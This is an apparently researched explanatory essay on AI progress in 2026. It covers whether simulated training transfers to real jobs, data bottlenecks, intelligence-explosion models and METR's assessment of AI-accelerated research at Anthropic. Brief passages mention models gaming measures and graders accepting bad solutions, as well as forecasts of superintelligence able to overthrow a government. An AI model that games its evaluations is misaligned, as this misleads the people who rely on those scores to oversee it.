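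Some work is also hard to copy at all. Patel says in *Grant Sanderson*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about AI and mathematics, that a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a model can attempt it hundreds of times from the same starting point. A model can do this with a half-finished program but not with a business negotiation. Even on a website, a thousand simultaneous attempts to buy the same item would trigger bot-blocking software.

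### Do skills learned in simulation carry over?

Developers don't need to simulate every workplace if practice in some makes a model better in others. Several 2026 studies find that it does, at least between similar kinds of task. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that a model's scores on two separate tests of tool use rose by 7.8 and 9.8 percentage points after it was trained on about 2,000 artificial tasks involving software tools. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), models practised looking up answers in fictional worlds, where facts memorised from the internet were useless. They did equally well in new fictional worlds of the same size, so they had learned how to search.

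The simulator can itself be a language model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents one that predicts how software would respond to an agent's actions. The model used a small set of real records to produce many practice sessions in the style of OpenClaw, the personal-agent program. A second model that practised in them improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another.

The largest of these studies, *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple, 2026), suggests that variety matters more than volume. It trained 849 models on different mixtures of artificial tasks and found that the amount and variety of a model's practice could predict how well it would do on outside tests. As the budget grew, adding new tools and databases helped more than adding tasks. This is encouraging for simulation, because software generated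 all of that variety.

Other results are less encouraging. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment each and tested them in others. Most improved in the unfamiliar environments, but they did considerably better in the one they had trained in, and some got worse elsewhere. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) made existing tasks harder by adding steps that depend on one another. Claude Opus 5's success rate on one set fell from 86.67% to 28.57%. Harder tasks should lower scores, so this doesn't test transfer between jobs, but it does show that a high score may be a poor guide to performance on a more complicated version of the same work.

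Skills can also transfer better in one direction than the other. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that small models trained on open-ended requests, with another model scoring the answers, improved at mathematics almost as much as models trained on mathematics. Training that relied on checking for correct answers, however, soon stopped helping with open-ended work. This gives some reason to doubt that practice on verifiable tasks will produce good judgement elsewhere, although the experiments covered only single replies, not long tasks.

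One explanation for why skills transfer supports Reed's view. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) finds strong transfer among mathematics, code and science, and attributes it to the large amount of material on all three in pretraining data. Practice may mostly bring out abilities that pretraining had already made possible, in which case it will help less with jobs that people rarely write about. However, developers can choose training environments that encourage transfer. Meta's *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that skills carry over better from environments that contain a lot of information and require more planning.

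In a debate with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*), Ryan Greenblatt says he expects that a random sample of the environments used to train Anthropic's Mythos would look very different from what its users do. Yet it is hard to name a kind of intellectual work in which models have not improved a lot since GPT-4. Developers changed much else over that period, so simulated practice can't explain all of the improvement. Still, the improvement is evidence against the strong version of Reed's first step, in which a model has to practise each skill separately.

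### Is the data missing or just private?

Reed's third step works only if there is no relevant data at all. That is sometimes the case, as in Reed's example of choosing between several new drone designs, where no existing record shows which would help Ukraine's war effort most.

For ordinary jobs, the data usually exists but belongs to someone else. The packaging wholesaler has years of records from old disputes, including the emails, delivery notes and final credits. *WorkGenesis* (2026) describes a method for turning such documents into practice tasks that include the files an employee would have had. An AI company could use this method without having an agent do any live work, but the company would still have to persuade the wholesaler to share its files.

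When there are a few hundred examples instead of none, it matters how much a model learns from each one, which researchers call sample efficiency. Reed and Patel (2026) both doubt that it has improved much. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel suggests that developers have mainly widened and improved the data. If that continues, a few hundred disputes will not be enough. But slow progress so far doesn't show that faster learning is impossible, and people learn the job from far fewer examples than current models need.

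### What a simulation leaves out

Reed gives two reasons why simulations can't replace real work. The first is that someone has to grade the results. According to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index had a similar problem. If graders are this unreliable in a field that developers understand well, they will probably be worse in fields that developers don't understand. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that artificial environments often contain mistakes, simplify the work and follow narrow templates.

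The second reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What people want, and how much they will pay, shows up only in what they choose to buy. This information doesn't exist before a product goes on sale, so an AI company can't obtain it from a database, and no simulator, however intelligent, can include it.

Suppose the wholesaler invents a box that keeps bread fresh for an extra day. No simulation can establish whether bakeries will pay 10p more for it. A good salesperson doesn't know the answer either, but knows how to find it by visiting a few bakeries, offering different prices and noticing who hesitates. Hayek's point applies to the answer, but much less to the skill of finding it.

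Reed's own analogy has the same weakness. Reed makes plans for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and finds that they fail within minutes of play against real opponents. But people who have played many times usually do better against opponents they have never met, because they have learned how to respond to moves they can't predict.

Real markets still limit how fast even a skilled system can learn. The wholesaler conducts about 40 hotel negotiations a year, so a system that needed the results of 4,000 would have to wait a century or pool a year of results from 100 such wholesalers. A system that needed only 40 could get them from this wholesaler in about a year. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much real experience a well-trained system would still need.

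### Patel's replies

Patel's view used to be closer to Reed's, and Reed cites the idea of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" to support that view. In December 2025 Patel argued that AI companies' spending on environments for office skills suggested that they expected models to keep generalising poorly. By November 2026 Patel thought that automated AI research would soon produce general ability, and defended this view against critics, including Cindy Wu, who had objected that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game.

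One of Patel's replies was that methods developed for narrow tasks have often turned out to work more broadly. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, but it also generates images well. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and these models are now useful in many other fields. An automated researcher could likewise find a better method by working on whatever it can measure.

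This is a good reply to the claim that narrow research produces only narrow results, but a weaker one to Reed's point about data. The transformer spread to images because the internet contains billions of them. Nobody has shown that it can learn to negotiate contracts from the few available records of negotiations.

Patel also argued that some measures of general ability are hard to fake. One is how accurately a model predicts text it has never seen, which developers already use to guide pretraining. Others are how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

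Predicting unseen text is hard to fake, but it doesn't settle the argument with Reed, who accepts that models are good at predicting descriptions of work. How quickly a model learns a new game is a better measure, because it tests the ability a new employee needs. But games are easier than jobs in that they usually have fixed rules and let players start again after a mistake.

Better data has driven much of AI progress, which Reed takes as a sign that models need more real-world data. Patel replied that machine-learning researchers made most of the improvements in data by finding better ways to filter it and to generate it artificially. Automated researchers could do the same without becoming experts in law or medicine.

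### What drove the improvement in pretraining

Patel based this partly on a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Others had already suspected the result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, and Beren Millidge argued the same in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

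For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. They trained small models on different pairings of recipe and text, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. For each improvement, they calculated how much less computing power a model needed to reach the same score.

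Newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains seem to overlap, because multiplying them gives 44-fold, while the study's figure for changing both together is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The finding that data mattered more is therefore more reliable than the exact ratio between the two gains.

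The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. For the 2025 collection, a trained program searched scrapes of the whole internet for the text most likely to improve a model. Selecting text is work for machine-learning researchers, as Patel says. Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could do it too, by training small models on different selections and seeing which model did best.

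But the study can't show that experts' data matters little, because it didn't test any. Most of the collections were different selections from the same web scrapes, and the researchers left out artificial data. They also looked only at pretraining, whereas companies use experts mainly in later training. They acknowledge that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning.

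The results also depend on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that added scientific papers, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than those trained on the Reddit-based collection from 2019. The researchers think this is because the benchmarks mostly test knowledge of ordinary web text. Such benchmarks would miss much of the value of specialised material, which Reed says AI companies lack. The models were also tiny, and careful filtering may help large ones less.

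On expert data, Greenblatt also argues that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing power as on data, and that environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better what to build and use AI to build it. Patel replied that oil is only 1.5% of the economy, yet the economy would stop without it. Greenblatt proposes a more useful comparison, between a model trained with today's methods and very few experts and one trained with 2024's methods and a great many. Greenblatt expects the first to do quite well, but nobody has published such an experiment.

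### A fast learner that needs only brief contact

Reed could be right that AI needs real experience but wrong about how much it needs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that an AI trained in a data centre would not know how to do most jobs, but argues that automated researchers could build a system that learns jobs as quickly as a person does, and then send it out to learn them.

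The argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both games. Similarly, evolution shaped human learning for hunting and gathering, and people now use it for string theory. Forethought proposes that AI companies develop a fast learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics. They would then test it on very different tasks, such as playing an online game or using specialist accounting software, and keep adjusting it until it worked on those too.

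In the debate with Patel, Greenblatt describes one way to train such a learner. Developers would build a huge number of environments in which the model starts without knowing what is going on, has limited resources and must learn quickly from its mistakes. A model that learned to do this well could pick up an engineer's job at the chip manufacturer TSMC without having practised it. Greenblatt sees an early sign of this in programming. In under an hour, a model can understand a large program about as well as a person does after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

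Gathering the workplace data need not take long. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, an AI system would have over 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. Employers may refuse to share this data because their methods set them apart from competitors. Forethought suggests that AI companies could pay them well, or train a separate system that works only for the employer that supplied the data. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the acceleration in AI research.

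Reed objects that researchers working only inside a data centre couldn't tell which learning method was best. To compare methods, they would need a wide range of real problems, as evolution had. A method chosen because it learns games and accounting software quickly might be good only at learning things with clear rules and fast feedback.

That is a serious risk, but companies could address it without first deploying AI throughout the economy. They could test a learning method in a few dozen real workplaces, chosen to be as different as possible, and in their own offices. Choosing a method requires a variety of workplaces, but far fewer than teaching AI every job would.

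The examples of general learning methods are only limited evidence that AI could become broadly capable without working in the real economy. AlphaZero mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, in a simulation that was perfect because the rules of Go are simple. It shows that one method can work in many fields, but not that it can work with little data. People are the only good example of learners who can master many fields with little data. Such learning is therefore possible, but AI researchers, human or automated, may not soon find out how to reproduce it.

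### What would settle the disagreement

Continued spending on environments is weak evidence for Reed's view. A company that expected to have a fast learner soon would have less reason to pay to train AI one skill at a time. But it might still buy environments to train the fast learner, or to automate AI research first.

Games offer an earlier test. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI by next year that can beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online shop. It would be useful to measure how many hours of play the AI needs, compared with a person, to beat games released after its training ended, because winning only after thousands of attempts would show persistence more than fast learning.

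Jobs would provide a more decisive test. An AI company could exclude several occupations from its training environments and the expert data it buys. It could then place each new model in the same few workplaces, give it the training a new employee gets, and record how many weeks it took to reach an experienced worker's standard. If one model needed a year, the next three months and the one after that three weeks, although none had practised the job before, that would strongly support the fast-learner view. If new models kept improving at the jobs their developers had simulated, but took as long as ever to learn the others, Reed would be right that AI has to learn most work by doing it.

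## How fast could AI research speed itself up?

An AI company that wants its models to practise a real job can start with its own staff's work. It already has the code, the failed experiments and the arguments about what to try next, so it doesn't have to persuade another employer to share them. Its staff can also often tell when a model has done the work badly. Much of the feedback is quick. For example, if an agent rewrites a program that trains models, the company can compare the speed of the old and new versions in minutes.

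AI research also differs from other jobs in what it produces. A better agent helps the wholesaler settle disputes faster, but a better research agent helps an AI company build a better model sooner, and the company can then use that model to develop the next one. If this loop were strong enough, AI progress would accelerate without any more chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

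AI companies have already handed much of their research work to AI. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, but GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

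### The condition for acceleration

Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and code. Researchers usually measure its efficiency by how much computing power it takes to reach a given result. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700.

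Suppose an AI company has fully automated its research and has a fixed number of chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. But the next improvement will be harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The table compares an *r* of 1.5 with an *r* of 0.7, assuming the first doubling of effort takes a year in both cases.

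| Doubling of total effort | Time if *r* = 1.5 | Efficiency afterwards | Time if *r* = 0.7 | Efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 2.8 times | 12 months | 1.6 times |
| Second | 8.5 months | 8 times | 14.8 months | 2.6 times |
| Third | 6 months | 23 times | 18.2 months | 4.3 times |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 64 times | 22.4 months | 7 times |

The second doubling takes twice as much research as the first. With *r* at 1.5, the company does research 2.8 times as fast after the first doubling, so the second takes about 8.5 months. With *r* at 0.7, it does research 1.6 times as fast, so the second takes almost 15 months. If *r* were exactly 1, every doubling would take 12 months.

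Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 and are based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The data are limited, though, and it is a big assumption that nothing else would get in the way.

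### What could slow the loop down

The number *r* already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the equation behind many of these models, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

improvement in efficiency per month = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

*L* is the amount of research labour, *A* is software efficiency and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, *L* is the company's computing power multiplied by *A*. Substituting this into the equation gives *A* an exponent of 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Since *r* is λ divided by β, this is the same condition as *r* being above 1.

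Computing power for experiments is harder to allow for. An idea for training a better model is of little use until someone has tested it, and testing takes chips. Suppose research output is the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experimental computing power. A hundred times as many AI researchers on the same chips would then do only ten times as much research. In the table's accelerating case, software that was 2.8 times as efficient would speed up research only 1.7 times. The next doubling of effort would therefore take longer than the last, and the feedback loop would fade. For the loop to accelerate under this assumption, *r* has to be above 2. If the historical estimates measure the return to people and chips together, none of the central ones is that high.

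Better software might also let each experiment use less compute, which would weaken this constraint. Chan and colleagues think this depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but other methods may work only at large scale.

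Tasks that are hard to automate could also limit the speed-up. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. The last 10% might include research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. Davidson and colleagues studied this kind of bottleneck in a 2026 paper on innovation networks, in which progress in one technology helps research in another. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson's team found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could still cause an explosion. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be automated last.

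Training also takes time. A run for a leading model can last three months or more, so even a company with perfect ideas could complete only about four a year if it did them one after another. It could partly get around this limit by improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the runs.

Ord shows that the time needed to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time, matters more than most models account for. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months, and the first four are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as capable as their predecessors. After a year, AI is 1,024 times as capable as at the start. This growth is faster than exponential, but as with the invoice agent's fixed feedback delay, capability never reaches infinity unless the generations keep getting shorter, for example from six months to three months to six weeks.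 Ord doesn't think real progress would reach infinity either way, but a minimum generation time would limit how suddenly an explosion could happen.

Ord also points out that the usual models describe an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence. They track how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips, but leave out the possibility that the company could make each one smarter. In that respect, they may underestimate how far the loop could go.

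### Is the loop strong enough yet?

People still do much of the research, so we can't tell from *r* alone whether progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues model the present situation as a network of effects. They multiply the effects along each path from better software to further improvements, then add the paths together. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, the total has to be above 1.

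Suppose making software 1% more efficient directly raises its monthly rate of improvement by 0.4%. It also makes AI systems 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8%. The second path contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, for a total of 0.8. Because this is below 1, progress slows unless the company adds people or chips. If AI became more useful in research, so that each 1% of capability raised the rate by 1.4%, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate by itself.

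Cunningham and colleagues make their own estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that each additional point must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% to reach the threshold. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make researchers 2.4 times as productive, compared with the four times needed. They think the effect per point has been growing and don't rule out reaching the threshold soon.

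The 9% applies while AI does part of the research, and the historical estimates of *r* would apply once AI did all of it, so the two don't conflict.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mainly to analyse data. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR could not freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

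METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence Anthropic could publish was its own version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding recent internal models, which the public hasn't seen, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With only the public models, one could argue that scores jumped once, when Anthropic developed Mythos, and that the pace didn't otherwise change.

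When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The gap is a good reason not to assume the whole industry is moving twice as fast.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably helped in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. But researchers reported "signs of life", suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

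Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the most important unknowns, so some of the evidence that would best improve their model exists but isn't public.

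Bot Mutiny reports two other complications. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Even with these limits, an outside evaluator can add to a company's own account. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a 2x speedup, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk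 Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

One alternative explanation is that Anthropic was late to benefit from an advance that had already helped OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025. Each company sped up once, at different times, whereas the leading edge of the whole industry would have sped up twice if AI-assisted research had doubled the pace again.

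Other evidence fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's figure of 1.4 across all developers is also roughly what we might expect if Anthropic was partly catching up.

However, METR saw internal evidence that its critics could not see, and it still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. The two explanations could also apply to different months, with reasoning methods starting the acceleration and AI-assisted research sustaining it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests another mixture, in which progress jumped when the larger Mythos models arrived and then continued at about 1.63 times the earlier rate. This matches METR's chart quite well.

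The next year should help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic was catching up, its progress should stay at the new rate or slow down. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, progress should speed up further as the assistants improve.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

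Suppose computing power and better software used to contribute equally to progress, one unit each per year. To double the total from two units to four, software must contribute three if computing power still contributes one. If experiments and research labour matter equally, tripling the output of research on the same chips takes nine times as much labour. With other reasonable assumptions, Cotra gets about four to nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks labour may need to increase about tenfold today.

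Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI boosts them about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's figure, but such estimates are unreliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its lack of detailed answer options, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

Counts of code are firmer evidence, but they don't measure productivity directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the figure in standard economic models to estimate how much coding agents alone boost research. In every model the boost was more than twofold, assuming that the new code was as good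 and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Tom's Hardware reports results from a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's research won't have sped up nearly as much, because feedback is quickest on this kind of task and engineers have presumably already optimised the code in the company's largest training runs.

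By the end of August, the heaviest users of coding agents at OpenAI had each reached $7,000 a day, which would come to $1.75 million per researcher over 250 working days. OpenAI must expect a lot from the agents to allow that, although running its own models costs it less than a customer would pay.

Even Cotra's tenfold increase might not be enough for the loop to sustain itself. On dprkay's reading, METR's chart shows Anthropic gaining 29 points a year on its index. A tenfold increase spread over 29 points is about 8% a point, close to Cunningham and colleagues' 9% and well short of the 15% they think necessary. This comparison is rough because it treats the two indexes as equivalent and averages over a year in which the later points may have helped much more than the earlier ones.

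*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), by Forethought researcher Tom Davidson, considers what METR's findings imply for each stage of the loop. The biggest change is to Davidson's estimate of how much extra research labour a company gets from a better model, which is now much higher. There is less new evidence on whether a shortage of chips will stop that labour from producing results. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but chips could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that the loop "could still go either way".

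### Will AI research follow mathematics?

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expected superintelligence to follow by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve high-school competition problems. In 2025 a model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours.

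Ord objected that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replied that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies need it even less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians value a concept such as group theory more than the answer to one obscure question, whereas an AI company is happy with a trick that makes training 5% cheaper, even if nobody understands why it works.

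Patel also thinks AI research contains many missed opportunities like those AI now finds in mathematics. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued that someone could have invented the transformer two years before its publication in 2017, because researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism. A very persistent AI system that knows many neighbouring fields might find such combinations of known ideas much sooner.

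The analogy with mathematics is convincing for producing ideas, but weaker for testing them. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, and a valid proof stays valid. A new training method needs an experiment, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The transformer example also relies on hindsight. In 2015 a researcher would have had to choose it from many combinations that looked equally promising, and an AI system that proposed them all would have needed enough chips to test them. Mathematics is therefore better evidence of how quickly AI could overcome a shortage of researchers than of how quickly it could overcome a shortage of experiments.

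### Forecasts

METR's report surprised several professional forecasters of AI progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, calculates that METR's findings imply a speedup of 1.7 times. The group says in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that even its most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance.

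The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By this it means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Its members also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which extend recent trends. Extending the improvement in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. Nearly all of the evidence comes from one company, and METR's report was the biggest single influence on the group, so these dates are not independent confirmation. If the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers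 is more accurate, the dates should be later.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing a government will exist within a year.

Later that month, Patel brought together two researchers who disagree about the software loop. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks there is a better than even chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance at about 20%.

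Erdil questions how much AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. An explosion would require better AI to use the same resources so much more efficiently that the loop continues through many tenfold improvements before it fades. That might compress ten years of progress into six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that this will happen.

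Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Once that happens, he expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more examples than a person to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly. This assumes that automated researchers can find a much better way for AI to learn, which human researchers have been trying to do for years.

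Despite their different forecasts, Kokotajlo and Erdil both think that even a 20% chance is high enough to need a serious plan. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, far later than Kokotajlo's, because in most of the futures Erdil considers likely, AI companies can't get most of the way there with software alone and have to wait for more chips and data.

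## How do revenue, chips and robots feed back into AI progress?

If better software can't keep AI progress accelerating by itself, AI companies will need more and better chips. Revenue from customers already helps pay for these. AI can also help engineers design better chips, and robots may one day build the factories that make them. In each case, more computing power leads to better AI, which earns more money or does more of the design and construction. These loops are slower than the software loop, but they could continue after it has faded.

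### From customers' payments to better models

AI companies can use revenue from current models to develop better ones. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.4 billion (about 15% of revenue) on serving its customers and $9.7 billion (about 60%) on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. If the future models are better, they bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing.

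Serving customers now earns far more than it costs. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says that a megawatt of computing power costs $10 million to $15 million, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. At that rate, the revenue from a megawatt that serves customers covers its own cost and that of at least two more. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on all its computing, including research, rose from 69 cents in late 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

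OpenAI is further than Anthropic from covering its costs with revenue. The table uses figures from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and from Anthropic's filing.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Compared with a year earlier | 12 times | Almost 3 times |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
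| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

OpenAI therefore spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue. The adjusted margins leave out some costs, such as paying staff in shares. With those costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. The revenue figures aren't fully comparable either, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of those sales.

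Anthropic's loop weakened in the third quarter, when its revenue rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in the second. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, which explains part of the slowdown. These cuts point to a weakness in the argument that a company with twice the chips will earn twice as much. If its rivals also have twice the chips, customers can demand lower prices. One quarter isn't enough to show that the loop is fading, though, especially since OpenAI's growth sped up over the same period.

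The money loop can contribute to acceleration even if it is too weak to sustain it alone. In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, the loop's strength is the effect of computing power on capability multiplied by the effect of capability on revenue. Suppose 1% more training compute makes AI 0.3% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability raises revenue by 2%. The loop's strength is then 0.6, below the threshold of 1, so it would fade on its own. But if the software loop has a strength of 0.5, the two add up to 1.1 and progress accelerates. This assumes that spending on computing rises in proportion to revenue and that the company can buy more chips without driving up their price.

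### Paying for chips before the revenue arrives

AI companies use investors' money to expand before they have earned the revenue to pay for it. Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in May 2026. It went public that November, selling 956 million shares at $83 each and raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The two sums total more than four times its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

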